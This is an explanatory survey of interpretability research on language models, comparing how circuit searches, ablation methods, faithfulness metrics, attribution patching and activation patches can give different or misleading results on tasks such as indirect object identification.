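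On IOI this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit gave the correct name a higher probability than the wrong one on every test sentence. They shared 96 of the 2,351 connections that appeared in either, an overlap of 4.1%. The researchers repeated the search for eight other tasks and found overlaps of 5% to 11%.

Chen and colleagues describe the 4.1% overlap as close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 connections, an overlap of 1.9%, so the real circuits shared about twice as many. The overlap also depends on the penalty. Without it, two searches from different random starting points gave circuits that overlapped by 18.5%.

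The circuits look much more alike when compared by component, with an overlap of 64.2%. But each circuit used around 70% of all the components, and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%. The 64.2% overlap is therefore weak evidence that the circuits share a special set of components.

The number of different explanations that pass depends on how strict the test is. Here a circuit only had to rank one name above another, so it could differ from the full model in most other ways. Chen and colleagues also used a different search method, Edge Pruning, with two objectives. When the circuits only had to choose the right name, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4%. When they had to match the full model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap was 34%. The second group of circuits was larger on average, with 499 connections instead of 320, but the stricter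 objective clearly left less room for the circuits to differ.

### A circuit with three connections

Chen and colleagues also ran the penalised search 20 times on IOI. Of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. A circuit of just those 11 still gave the right name more than 90% of the time. The researchers then reduced it to three connections, which scored 86.7%. These run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value input of one attention head in the eleventh layer, and from that head to the output.

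In this circuit, the head's queries and keys receive no information about the sentence, so the head must give every position the same weight and output an average over the whole sentence. The repeated name enters that average twice and the other name once, which may be enough to tell them apart. Wang and colleagues instead describe name mover heads that attend to the right name and copy it. A circuit can therefore get most answers right by a method very different from the one researchers attribute to the full model.

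Chen and colleagues argue that even these three connections aren't essential. Removing any one of them from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, although removing any two reduced it to about 31%. When they excluded all three from the search, they found no circuit that scored above 80% on the full task, but they found accurate ones after splitting the sentences into two groups by the order of the names.

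However, the split makes the task easier, because in one group the answer is always the first name mentioned, and in the other it is always the second. A circuit can succeed within either group by using position alone, without detecting which name is repeated. These circuits therefore don't show that the model can do the original task without the three connections.

The paper also has a theorem that accurate circuits with little overlap should exist, assuming each connection adds a fixed amount to the model's output scores. There are so many possible circuits that two of them must add up to nearly the same scores, just as two people in a large enough crowd must share a birthday.

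This proof is weaker support than the experiments. It is based on 156 removable connections in a model like GPT-2 small, which allow at most 2¹⁵⁶, or about 9 × 10⁴⁶, circuits. If researchers sort each output score into one of only ten ranges, 47 scores have more possible combinations than there are circuits, so the proof no longer guarantees that two circuits will match. With two scores per sentence, the guarantee ends at about two dozen sentences. The counting also shows only that two circuits agree with each other, because their agreement with the full model is one of the theorem's assumptions.

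### Whether different circuits are different mechanisms

Chen and colleagues call their circuits competing mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues, whose team also included Jingcheng Niu, reached a different conclusion about other circuits that looked distinct. They studied a copying task in which a model reads a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and has to continue with "D". They kept the task the same but drew the tokens from four bands, from rare to common in the training data, and used a fifth, mixed set as a control.

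ACDC found the circuits by working backwards from the output and deleting connections whose removal had little effect. Three searches for each of the five token-frequency bands, in each of five Pythia models, gave 75 circuits. The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were consistently larger. Taken alone, these differences would suggest that the models process rare and common tokens differently.

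The researchers tested this by running each circuit on the other bands' tokens. Connections found only in one band's circuits generally helped on the other bands too. The connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model larger than 70 million parameters. In interchange interventions, activations from one band could replace those from another. Repeated searches within a single band also gave different circuits, so some of the variation came from the search itself.

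This null result could mean that the tests were too insensitive. To check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the same procedure then detected the difference. On the copying task, the procedure could reliably detect a circuit's advantage on its own band only if it was at least 0.013 to 0.026 (depending on the model) on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. The researchers didn't look for specialisation at particular token positions or in individual features within a component.

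The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found that a search returns one of many acceptable circuits, and that these circuits share a part that accounts for most of their performance. This part is the core in the copying task and the 11 connections that solve more than 90% of sentences in the IOI task. The 96 connections shared by the two IOI circuits may therefore matter far more than an overlap of 4.1% implies.

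They do disagree about what a difference in connections means. Chen and colleagues compared their circuits by accuracy, overlap and how the connections were spread across layers. None of these comparisons shows whether the circuits compute different things on the way to the answer. The two IOI circuits could send the same information along different routes, or they could use different methods, as the three-connection circuit seems to. Swapping activations between them, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did between frequency bands, would help settle this. Until someone does that, the evidence doesn't justify the term "competing mechanisms".

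Whether the two routes count as one mechanism or two also depends on the level of detail. In the three-unit network, the values of units 1 and 2 always add up to the value of unit 3, so both routes deliver the same signal. A description of that signal alone can treat them as one mechanism, but an explanation of how the network produces it has to include two.

### Which claims an intervention supports

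Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about neural networks using Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which has three rungs (association, intervention and counterfactual). Evidence from one rung doesn't by itself support a claim on the next rung up. Their main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

| Rung | Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
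|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Activations in a layer predict whether the model refuses | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | This change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new attacks |
| Counterfactual | On one harmful prompt that the model obeyed, a particular change would have made it refuse | A claim about that run | The same claim about other prompts |

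Circuit discovery belongs on the second rung. According to Joshi and colleagues, it shows that ablating a circuit changes the model's behaviour on the tested prompts, for the chosen kind of ablation. The claim that the circuit is a key mediator of the behaviour belongs on the third rung, and they say that ablation doesn't yet show that the behaviour has a unique location. For example, each of the rival IOI circuits can choose the right name with everything else set to zero, but this doesn't show that GPT-2 small normally uses either one to choose the name.

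Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. In a neural network, however, a researcher can check some counterfactuals directly by rerunning the same prompt with any specified change to the activations. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to test. For example, to test whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, the researcher has to know which change in the activations amounts to recognising harm, and that is usually the point in dispute.

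Even on the right rung, the evidence may support a group of explanations rather than a single one. Joshi and colleagues call this an equivalence class, meaning a set of hypotheses that researchers can't tell apart using the available interactions with the model. Researchers can still make firm claims about what these hypotheses have in common. In the three-unit network, all five successful sets of units pass on a signal that is positive exactly when the bits differ, so that claim holds whichever set a search returns.

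More interventions can rule out some of the explanations that pass the same test. Testing each circuit in isolation can't distinguish the explanation based on unit 3 from the one based on units 1 and 2. In the full network, ablating unit 3 changes no answers, and neither does ablating units 1 and 2 together, but ablating all three makes the network answer "no" every time. These results rule out both single-route explanations and show that the network has two routes, either of which is enough without the other.

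## One circuit scored with different ablations and metrics

The same explanation can score very differently on different tests. The best-studied case is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for IOI in GPT-2 small. Its score of 87% depends on both the circuit and how they ablated the rest of the network.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, define an ablation test by six choices.

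| Choice | Some of the options | What Wang and colleagues chose |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, SAE features | Attention heads |
| What to ablate | Whole components, connections between them, complete paths from input to output | Whole components |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, value on another input, noise | Mean |
| Positions in the text | All positions, or specific ones | Specific positions |
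| Direction | Damage a clean run, or restore a corrupted one | Damage a clean run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

In a comparison of seven earlier studies, no two had made the same six choices. Researchers must also choose a measure, such as the logit difference or the share of correct answers.

The last two choices affect how strict the test is. Restoring the circuit's activations in a corrupted run is more lenient than ablating everything outside the circuit in a clean run, because the clean signal can also leave the circuit's components through connections that aren't in the circuit.

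### The IOI circuit re-scored

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated every connection outside the circuit, the scores rose substantially. With the circuit's own token positions, the median score was well above 100%, meaning that on a typical sentence the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

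This is a problem for the circuit because, of all the versions they tried, this test best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed. A faithful circuit should behave like the full model, so a score far above 100% is a mismatch, just as a low one is. Ablating connections removes everything that ablating whole components removes, plus the unlisted connections between the circuit's heads. On balance, those connections must have pushed the model away from the right answer.

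In other tasks, ablating connections has the opposite effect. In the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing connection of the circuit's components than when they kept only the selected connections. So a fixed correction can't convert a score from one kind of test into a score from the other.

Other changes to the IOI test affected the scores. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only when ablating whole components. Ablating at every token position, instead of using the positions in the circuit, also lowered the scores. Averaging over a larger set of reference sentences raised the scores. The circuit did better on sentences where the right name comes second ("John and Mary … John") than on those where it comes first.

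Miller and colleagues found a more extreme case in a circuit for recalling which of three sports a famous athlete plays. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it was right about 33% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. When they used resample ablation instead, it was right 0% of the time. The replacement activations always came from a sentence about an athlete in a different sport, so they carried a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% with resample ablation. This doesn't refute the original work, which aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact rather than to find a complete circuit. But it shows that resample ablation can add a competing signal as well as remove the original one.

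### Averages and single sentences

The order of the arithmetic matters too. Suppose a researcher tests a circuit on two sentences and gets these invented logit differences:

| Sentence | Full model | Circuit | Circuit as a share of full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Second | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 140% |

Dividing the average for the circuit by the average for the full model gives 3 / 3 = 100%. Averaging the two percentages gives 140%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. Miller and colleagues got a substantially higher score for the IOI circuit with the second.

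Neither number describes this circuit well. The circuit's difference is off by 1 on both sentences, and the ratio of averages hides this because the errors cancel. The average of ratios gives most weight to sentences on which the full model's difference between the two names is close to zero. If the full model's difference were 0.01 and the circuit's were 2, that one sentence would score 20,000%. Miller and colleagues found a few sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

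Even the middle half of the sentences had scores that spanned up to 50 percentage points with the test held fixed. The IOI circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Since the method didn't change, this variation suggests that the explanation leaves out something that differs between sentences.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) still uses the ratio of averages, with mean ablation, but first subtracts the fully ablated model's score from both averages. If the full model averages 3, the circuit 2 and the fully ablated model 1, the circuit recovers 50% with the subtraction and 67% without it. The study also reports completeness, a test of whether ablating only the circuit damages the behaviour about as much as ablating the whole model.

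### Adding noise or changing a word

Such choices also affect which components researchers find. Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise to the key tokens with swapping them for similar ones, for example changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in".

Zhang and Nanda first looked at how GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, recalls facts. An earlier study had used noise and concluded that this recall depends mostly on MLPs in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject. With noise, Zhang and Nanda also found a clear peak in the MLPs' effect around layer 16. The peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replaced tokens, where it was hardly visible.

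Part of the peak also depends on how many layers the experimenter restores at once. In the original setting, restoring several neighbouring MLPs together had an effect 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of their separate effects. The layers may together do something that none can do alone, or the joint patch may stop corrupted information from re-entering between them. In either case, the peak applies to the group of layers and doesn't locate the fact in any one of them.

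On IOI, the two corruptions picked out different heads. When the metric was the probability of the right name, replacement detected three of the four S-inhibition heads, while noise detected two. One head that helps the model notice a repeated name appeared to hurt performance under noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the network's normal operation, and they recommend replacement where suitable words exist. But noise doesn't always exaggerate, since replacement gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks.

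The result also depends on which word is changed. The search that missed two of the three name mover heads had changed only the second occurrence of the repeated name. When Zhang and Nanda instead changed the first occurrence and the other name, almost every method they tried found all three heads. This corruption changes the names themselves, so it exposes the heads that copy them.

### Probability and logit difference

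GPT-2 small has two attention heads that lower the score of the correct name in indirect object identification (IOI) sentences. Patching detected both when scored by logit difference, but missed one when it used replaced tokens and was scored by probability.

Probability missed one of the two harmful heads because it can't fall below zero. After the corruption, the model gave the original answer an average probability of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower this average by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which for negative effects meant −0.027 or below. The missed head had an effect of −0.022. With a stronger corruption that replaced all the names, the original answer's probability fell to 0.0005, and the probability metric detected neither head. The logit difference has no such lower limit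 and still detected both.

In the factual recall experiments, the choice of metric could even reverse which tokens appeared more important. With noise as the ablation, the effects of all layers at the subject's last token added up to 1.74 times the total for its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times when measured by logit difference. Only the probability result supports the claim that the model recalls facts at the subject's last token.

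Zhang and Nanda generally recommend the logit difference. But this metric compares only two possible answers, so a circuit can reproduce the full model's difference between "Mary" and "John" exactly while giving a high score to a word that the full model would never choose.

### Searching for the least harmful replacement

An ablation can lower performance both by removing information the network needs and by inserting a replacement value that misleads later layers. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. Only deletion should count when measuring how much a component contributes.

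In an invented example, a component outputs 10 for statements (70% of inputs) and 20 for questions (30%). Later layers produce the correct output for a statement only if they receive 10, and for a question only if they receive 20.

| Ablation | Replacement value | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 100% |
| Mean | 13 | 100% |
| Resample | 10 or 20, from a random input | 42% |
| Optimal | 10 | 30% |

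Without the component's information, the rest of the network does best by treating every input as a statement, which is wrong 30% of the time. The replacement value causes any error above 30%. Optimal ablation uses the constant that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do better on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and its average loss can't be lower than that of the best constant in the mixture.

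Li and Janson ablated single attention heads and MLPs on IOI and measured how much the loss increased under each method. For the median component, the increase under optimal ablation was 33% of that under mean ablation, 18% of that under resample ablation and 11% of that under zero ablation. If the constants fitted for optimal ablation are close to the best ones, most of the increase under the older methods came from their replacement values.

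In a search for IOI circuits with 1,000 connections, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 62% lower than the best under mean ablation and 88% lower than the best under resample ablation. Its loss was also 32% lower than that of the best circuit found when ablated activations were replaced with those from a matched sentence containing different names.

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand also compared better with other circuits under optimal ablation. Other circuits of the same size had a loss at most 29% lower than that of the manual circuit. Under the other ablations, the search found smaller circuits with losses 84 to 85% lower. Li and Janson take this as support for their method, because the manual circuit came from a careful study of the model and so arguably contains the important components. But they are assuming that the circuit is right, which a faithfulness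 test is supposed to check.

A fitted value also depends on choices, such as the set of inputs and the definition of loss, and gradient descent may not find the best value. In the circuit experiments, the researchers fitted the constants together with the circuit, so the constants could make up for some of what the circuit lacked. A constant can't indicate whether the answer is "Mary" or "John", but it can help on every IOI sentence, for example by making names more likely in general. A circuit that scores well with this help might not produce a name without it.

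### Two summary scores in a benchmark

Researchers who want to compare methods for finding circuits need to fix these choices in advance. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, replace activations with those from a fixed partner for each input. They ask each method for circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and calculate faithfulness at each size:

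faithfulness = (circuit − fully ablated model) / (full model − fully ablated model)

They then summarise the results with two metrics. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and a horizontal line at 1, and lower is better.

Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.4 at nearly every size and another's have 0.6. Their CPRs are about 1.4 and 0.6, so the first method looks much better. Their CMDs are both about 0.4, because both differ from the full model's behaviour by the same amount. A method scores well on CPR by finding components that promote the right answer, and on CMD by matching the whole model, including the components that work against that answer. The high median for the IOI circuit would count in its favour under CPR and against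 it under CMD.

Mueller and colleagues also compared three ablation methods by using each to estimate the importance of connections in GPT-2 small for IOI, then building circuits from the most important ones. Circuits found using the partner inputs did best, with a CMD of 0.03, compared with 0.28 for the mean, 0.29 for optimal ablation and 0.75 for random circuits. However, the final test also used the partner inputs, which gave that method an advantage. In a model trained to contain a known circuit, the mean recovered the true connections slightly better than the partner inputs did.

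Optimal ablation leaves a lot of freedom in how its constants are fitted. *MIB* fits a constant for each component in advance, starting from the mean, to reduce errors on the task. Li and Janson, who proposed the method, fitted constants during the circuit search to match the full model's predictions. The benchmark's result for "optimal ablation" therefore does not test exactly their method.

### Circuits in weight-sparse models

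Even very simple circuits can pass one kind of test and fail another. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with the rest of the model mean-ablated.

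At the same level of performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. The circuit that determines whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark has only nine connections. Ablating the circuits while leaving the rest of the network intact badly damaged performance, so they passed tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

In an appendix, Gao and colleagues report that the circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. Activations with the same claimed meaning were interchangeable for some tasks but not all. In early experiments, they also found that resampling everything outside the circuit was by itself a much harder test than mean ablation.

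They argue that mean ablation is still unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because strange values should harm performance much more often than help it. This is plausible, but their procedure also rescaled and shifted the circuit's output scores after the search. They say it is unclear whether that is justified in general. A later replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't match the models' "true computations".

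Mean ablation is sometimes the stricter option. Gao and colleagues also tried swapping activations between paired inputs, which made good scores much easier to get. In one of their tasks, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both inputs in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations leaves the name intact everywhere in the network, and a circuit can pass without the part that copies the name to where the model uses it. The mean, which they took over general training data, removes the name, so the circuit has to include that part.

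On IOI, by contrast, resample ablation was stricter than mean ablation. The two results are compatible because the replacement values on IOI came from sentences with unrelated names, while those on the Python task came from paired inputs that were almost identical. Readers can therefore tell little about how strict a test is from a label such as "resample ablation" unless the researcher also specifies which inputs the values came from.

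### When gradients stand in for patches

The gradient-based estimates that often replace actual patches in large models are known as attribution patching. The gradient measures how quickly the output score changes when an activation changes by a tiny amount. Attribution patching assumes that the score keeps changing at the same rate all the way to the new activation:

estimated effect = gradient × change in activation

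Suppose the score is the square of an activation, and a patch changes the activation from 1 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, so multiplying it by the change in activation gives an estimate of 2 × 2 = 4, half the true value. The estimate is wrong because the gradient changes between 1 and 3. Adding half the gradient's rate of change times the square of the change in activation gives 4 + ½ × 2 × 2² = 8, which is exact in this case.

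Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of attribution patching's error in language models to the layers after the patched component. Earlier corrections were based on the curvature of the component's own response. The curvature of the whole path to the output was 2 to 66 times larger than this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting with the local curvature alone produced errors above 750%, much worse than making no correction.

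Their own correction uses the curvature of the whole path and can split a large change into smaller steps. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
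| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The correction works well in some cases, but on factual recall it leaves most of the error in place. For Pythia-410M, a single step overshoots and makes the estimate worse.

These errors can change which components enter a circuit. In GPT-2 small, one head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by direct patching but 27th by attribution patching. The correction moved it to 12th. Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, which compares the size of the correction with the original estimate. On Pythia-410M, their recommended threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large. This makes the score more useful for choosing which components to patch directly than for rejecting results.

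Accurate estimates for single connections don't guarantee a good circuit. In the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues also built circuits from actual patches of one connection at a time. For IOI this gave the best CMD in GPT-2 small, but in Qwen-2.5, a more recent model with 0.5 billion parameters, the CMD was 0.49, worse than the 0.16 for simple attribution patching. They used fewer examples for the actual patches because these take more compute. They also point out that effects measured one at a time may not predict what happens when many connections are ablated together.

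### Different questions and real errors

Miller and colleagues conclude that much of the variation between tests arises because the tests require the circuit to do different tasks. Zero ablation removes even the signal that the next word should be a name, so a circuit that passes must contain whatever produces that signal. Mean ablation over similar sentences leaves the signal in place, so the circuit only has to choose between names. The two tests therefore need not give the same score or the same circuit. In a network compiled from a known program, Miller and colleagues found a connection that belongs to the correct circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

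Other differences are errors. Attribution patching tries to predict the result of a specific patch, and a researcher can check the prediction by performing that patch. Testing whole components is the wrong test for a claim about connections. When a misleading replacement value lowers the score, part of the result reflects the replacement rather than the circuit. The wide spread between IOI sentences is also hard to attribute to a difference in the question, because it appears when everything about the test stays the same.

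Repeating a test with another ablation can help separate these cases. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, uses zero ablation and then repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. If the results are similar, they probably don't depend on the replacement value. If they differ, the circuit may still be right for one of the two tasks, and the researcher has to state which task the explanation was meant to cover.

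## Interventions that put a network in states it never reaches on its own

A patched network may enter a state that no ordinary input produces, and its behavior there may not show how it normally works. The proof that any algorithm can align with any network uses such states by design, but standard patching methods can also produce them by accident.

### Mixing two ordinary activations

A patch can give each neuron a value that it also takes on ordinary inputs, yet produce a combination that never occurs. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) considers two neurons whose values, plotted as a point, always fall within a disc of radius r around zero. The patch takes the first neuron's value from one input and the second neuron's value from another. If those inputs give the points (r, 0) and (0, r), both on the edge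 of the disc, the patch produces (r, r). Its distance from the centre is √(r² + r²) = r√2, about 41% more than the disc's radius.

Other shapes have the same problem. Grant and colleagues prove that for convex shapes (those without dents or holes), every such mixture stays inside only if the shape is a box with sides parallel to the neuron axes. This means each neuron's range can't depend on the values of the others, which is unlikely when neurons respond to related things.

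Grant and colleagues then measured the effect in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, for three methods. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two groups of inputs. SAE reconstruction replaces an activation with the sparse autoencoder's approximation of it. The third method was a version of DAS that also learns how many directions to patch. For each method, they calculated how far the altered activations would have to move, on average, to match a set of ordinary ones. All three distances were larger than the distance between two sets of ordinary activations. This was true of SAE reconstruction even though the researchers hadn't changed any features, only passed the activations through the autoencoder. They stress that these distances alone don't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

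Some interventions make changes far larger than those the network makes on its own. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examines steering, which adds a fixed vector to an activation to change a model's behaviour. In two models, the steering vectors had lengths of 210.80 and 20.22, while the median natural changes in the activation were 2.74 and 0.78 respectively. Steering vectors shortened to the natural size had almost no effect. In one of the models, a full-size vector for a different task worked slightly better than the right one, so the effect in that model wasn't specific to the task.

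Researchers can check whether an intervention has put a network in an unnatural state, but the check has to be sensitive enough. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that activations after steering, patching and noising had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, and concludes that they stayed within natural variation. However, activations from different ordinary trials mostly had similarities between 0.997 and 1 to each other, so an activation could pass the 0.99 threshold and still fall outside that range. Cosine similarity also hardly distinguishes one ordinary trial from another, so it may miss an important change. The study's second argument is more convincing. The interventions moved activations by similar amounts at several token positions but affected the answer only when applied at one of them, which general disruption wouldn't explain.

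### Harmless and pernicious changes

Grant and colleagues call a departure from ordinary activations harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect later layers. If a later layer uses only the sum of two neurons, adding 3 to one and subtracting 3 from the other doesn't affect that layer. Similarly, if a later layer uses only the sign of a value, changing the value without changing its sign has no effect.

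A pernicious departure activates a hidden pathway, or changes the network's behaviour in a way that doesn't show up on the tested inputs. Grant and colleagues built a small network to illustrate this. It has three hidden units that can't go below zero, and it answers "A" if their sum is positive and "B" otherwise. Class A and class B each have two ordinary activations. Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between the classes to the class B activations.

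| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both patches produce the expected answer, but in the first, the answer comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive on all four ordinary activations. A researcher who looked only at the outputs would count this result as evidence about how the network recognises class A.

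Grant and colleagues move the patched activation to the nearest mixture of ordinary class A activations. Unit 3 then stays inactive and the answer returns to "B". They take this as confirmation that the patch worked because it departed from ordinary activations. But the same correction also undoes the second patch, which worked through unit 1, and class A does use that unit. The nearest mixture is the midpoint of the two class A activations, which the network happens to classify as "B". Moving activations back towards ordinary ones can therefore remove real effects as well as artificial ones.

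In an extension of this network, the output also depends on a context value, and a high enough value changes the output to "C". On ordinary activations, the context value has to exceed 1 for this to happen, but with the first patch in place, the switch happens at 0.75. An experimenter who tested only context values below 0.75 would see the expected output every time and miss the change.

Whether a departure from the network's normal states does harm depends on the claim being tested. Suppose adding a certain vector makes the network answer "A" by way of unit 3. This result supports the claim that the vector produces that answer, but it is misleading as evidence that the network normally recognises class A this way. A change can mislead even when it has no effect on later layers. If those layers use only the sum of two neurons, adding 3 to one and subtracting 3 from the other doesn't affect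 them, but it gives a false picture of what each neuron normally contributes. Grant and colleagues have no general method for deciding which departures undermine which claims.

### Keeping patched activations close to ordinary ones

Their remedy is to reduce all departures, harmful or not. If a DAS patch is meant to give one variable a new value and leave another unchanged, some ordinary inputs will already have that combination of values. The researchers average the activations on those inputs and use the average as a target. They then train the DAS directions both to produce the right output and to keep the patched activation near the target:

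total loss = output loss + ε × distance from the target

The number ε sets how much the distance matters. In the 7-billion-parameter model, small values of ε brought the patched activations closer to ordinary ones without lowering IIA.

They also tested the idea on a small network with ten classes, this time training on the distance alone. The gap between patched and ordinary activations, measured along the two directions that determine the class, fell from 0.032 to 0.007. IIA was nearly perfect with either kind of training. But when they learned the directions on one group of classes and tested them on another, training on distance gave higher IIA. Across 30 training runs, those with larger gaps also did worse on the new classes.

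Smaller departures from ordinary activations make hidden pathways less likely but don't rule them out, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge. The method also uses the proposed algorithm to decide which ordinary activations belong in each target. If the algorithm is wrong, the patched activations may end up close to the wrong ordinary activations.

Another approach is to change the path an intervention takes. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), the activations for different predicted distributions of numbers lie along a curve. Moving an activation in a straight line between two points on the curve produced predictions unlike any of the intended distributions. Moving it along the curve kept the predictions much closer to the intended ones.

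### A patch that creates its own pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a way for patches along learned directions to succeed for the wrong reason. Their example is a network that copies a number x to its output. It has three hidden units with the values x, 0 and x, and computes

output = 2 × (second unit) + (third unit)

The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second unit could change the output, but it is dormant, meaning it has the same value on every input. Only the third unit both varies with the input and affects the output.

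We can treat the first two units as one component and the third as a path that bypasses it. The component's activation is (1, 0) when x = 1 and (−1, 0) when x = −1. We take x = 1 as the base and x = −1 as the source, and patch along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The source minus the base is (−2, 0), and its projection onto v is (−1, −1). Adding this projection to the base gives (0, −1). The third unit is still 1, so the output is 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, which matches the source's output.

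| What is patched | Component's activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 1 |
| First unit | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Both units | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| Diagonal direction | (0, −1) | −1 |

Patching the whole component has no effect, yet patching one direction inside it makes the component appear to determine the answer. The first unit, which the output ignores, differs between the inputs, and the diagonal patch converts half of that difference into a change in the second unit, which is normally dormant. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and prove that it is strongest when the direction mixes the ignored and dormant parts equally.

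The derivation suggests testing whether a direction is illusory by removing the part of it that does not affect the output and patching along what remains. If the direction is illusory, the effect should mostly disappear.

Makelov and colleagues applied this to the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They chose an MLP that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, located between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. They used DAS to search the MLP's 3,072 neurons for a direction that encodes which name comes first. The MLP's output has only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation have no effect on it. For comparison, they ran DAS on the residual stream just after this layer.

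The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average. The last column gives the share of sentences on which the model predicted the wrong name after the patch.

| What is patched | Logit difference removed | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, ignored part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
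| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, ignored part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Removing the ignored part eliminates most of the effect of the direction in the MLP, but almost none of the effect of the direction in the residual stream. For the residual stream, the ignored part is whatever has no effect on the name movers' queries. The test sentences used new names, places, objects and wording, so DAS hadn't just memorised its training examples. Searching for 100 directions in the MLP instead of one gave the same pattern: the effect fell from 62% to 17%.

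The researchers repeated the experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using 40 pairs of facts. For each pair, they trained a direction to change the model's answer, for example so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Patching along this direction often worked, but patching the whole MLP, or the direction with its ignored part removed, had almost no effect. They also showed that a well-known method for editing facts in a model's weights is nearly equivalent to such a patch in many layers. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the model stored the fact in the edited layer.

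### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, object to both the test and the experiments.

They first test the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine in the copying network, the third unit. Treating all three units as one layer, they split this direction, (0, 0, 1), into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder alone has only 20% of the original effect, so the direction fails the test.

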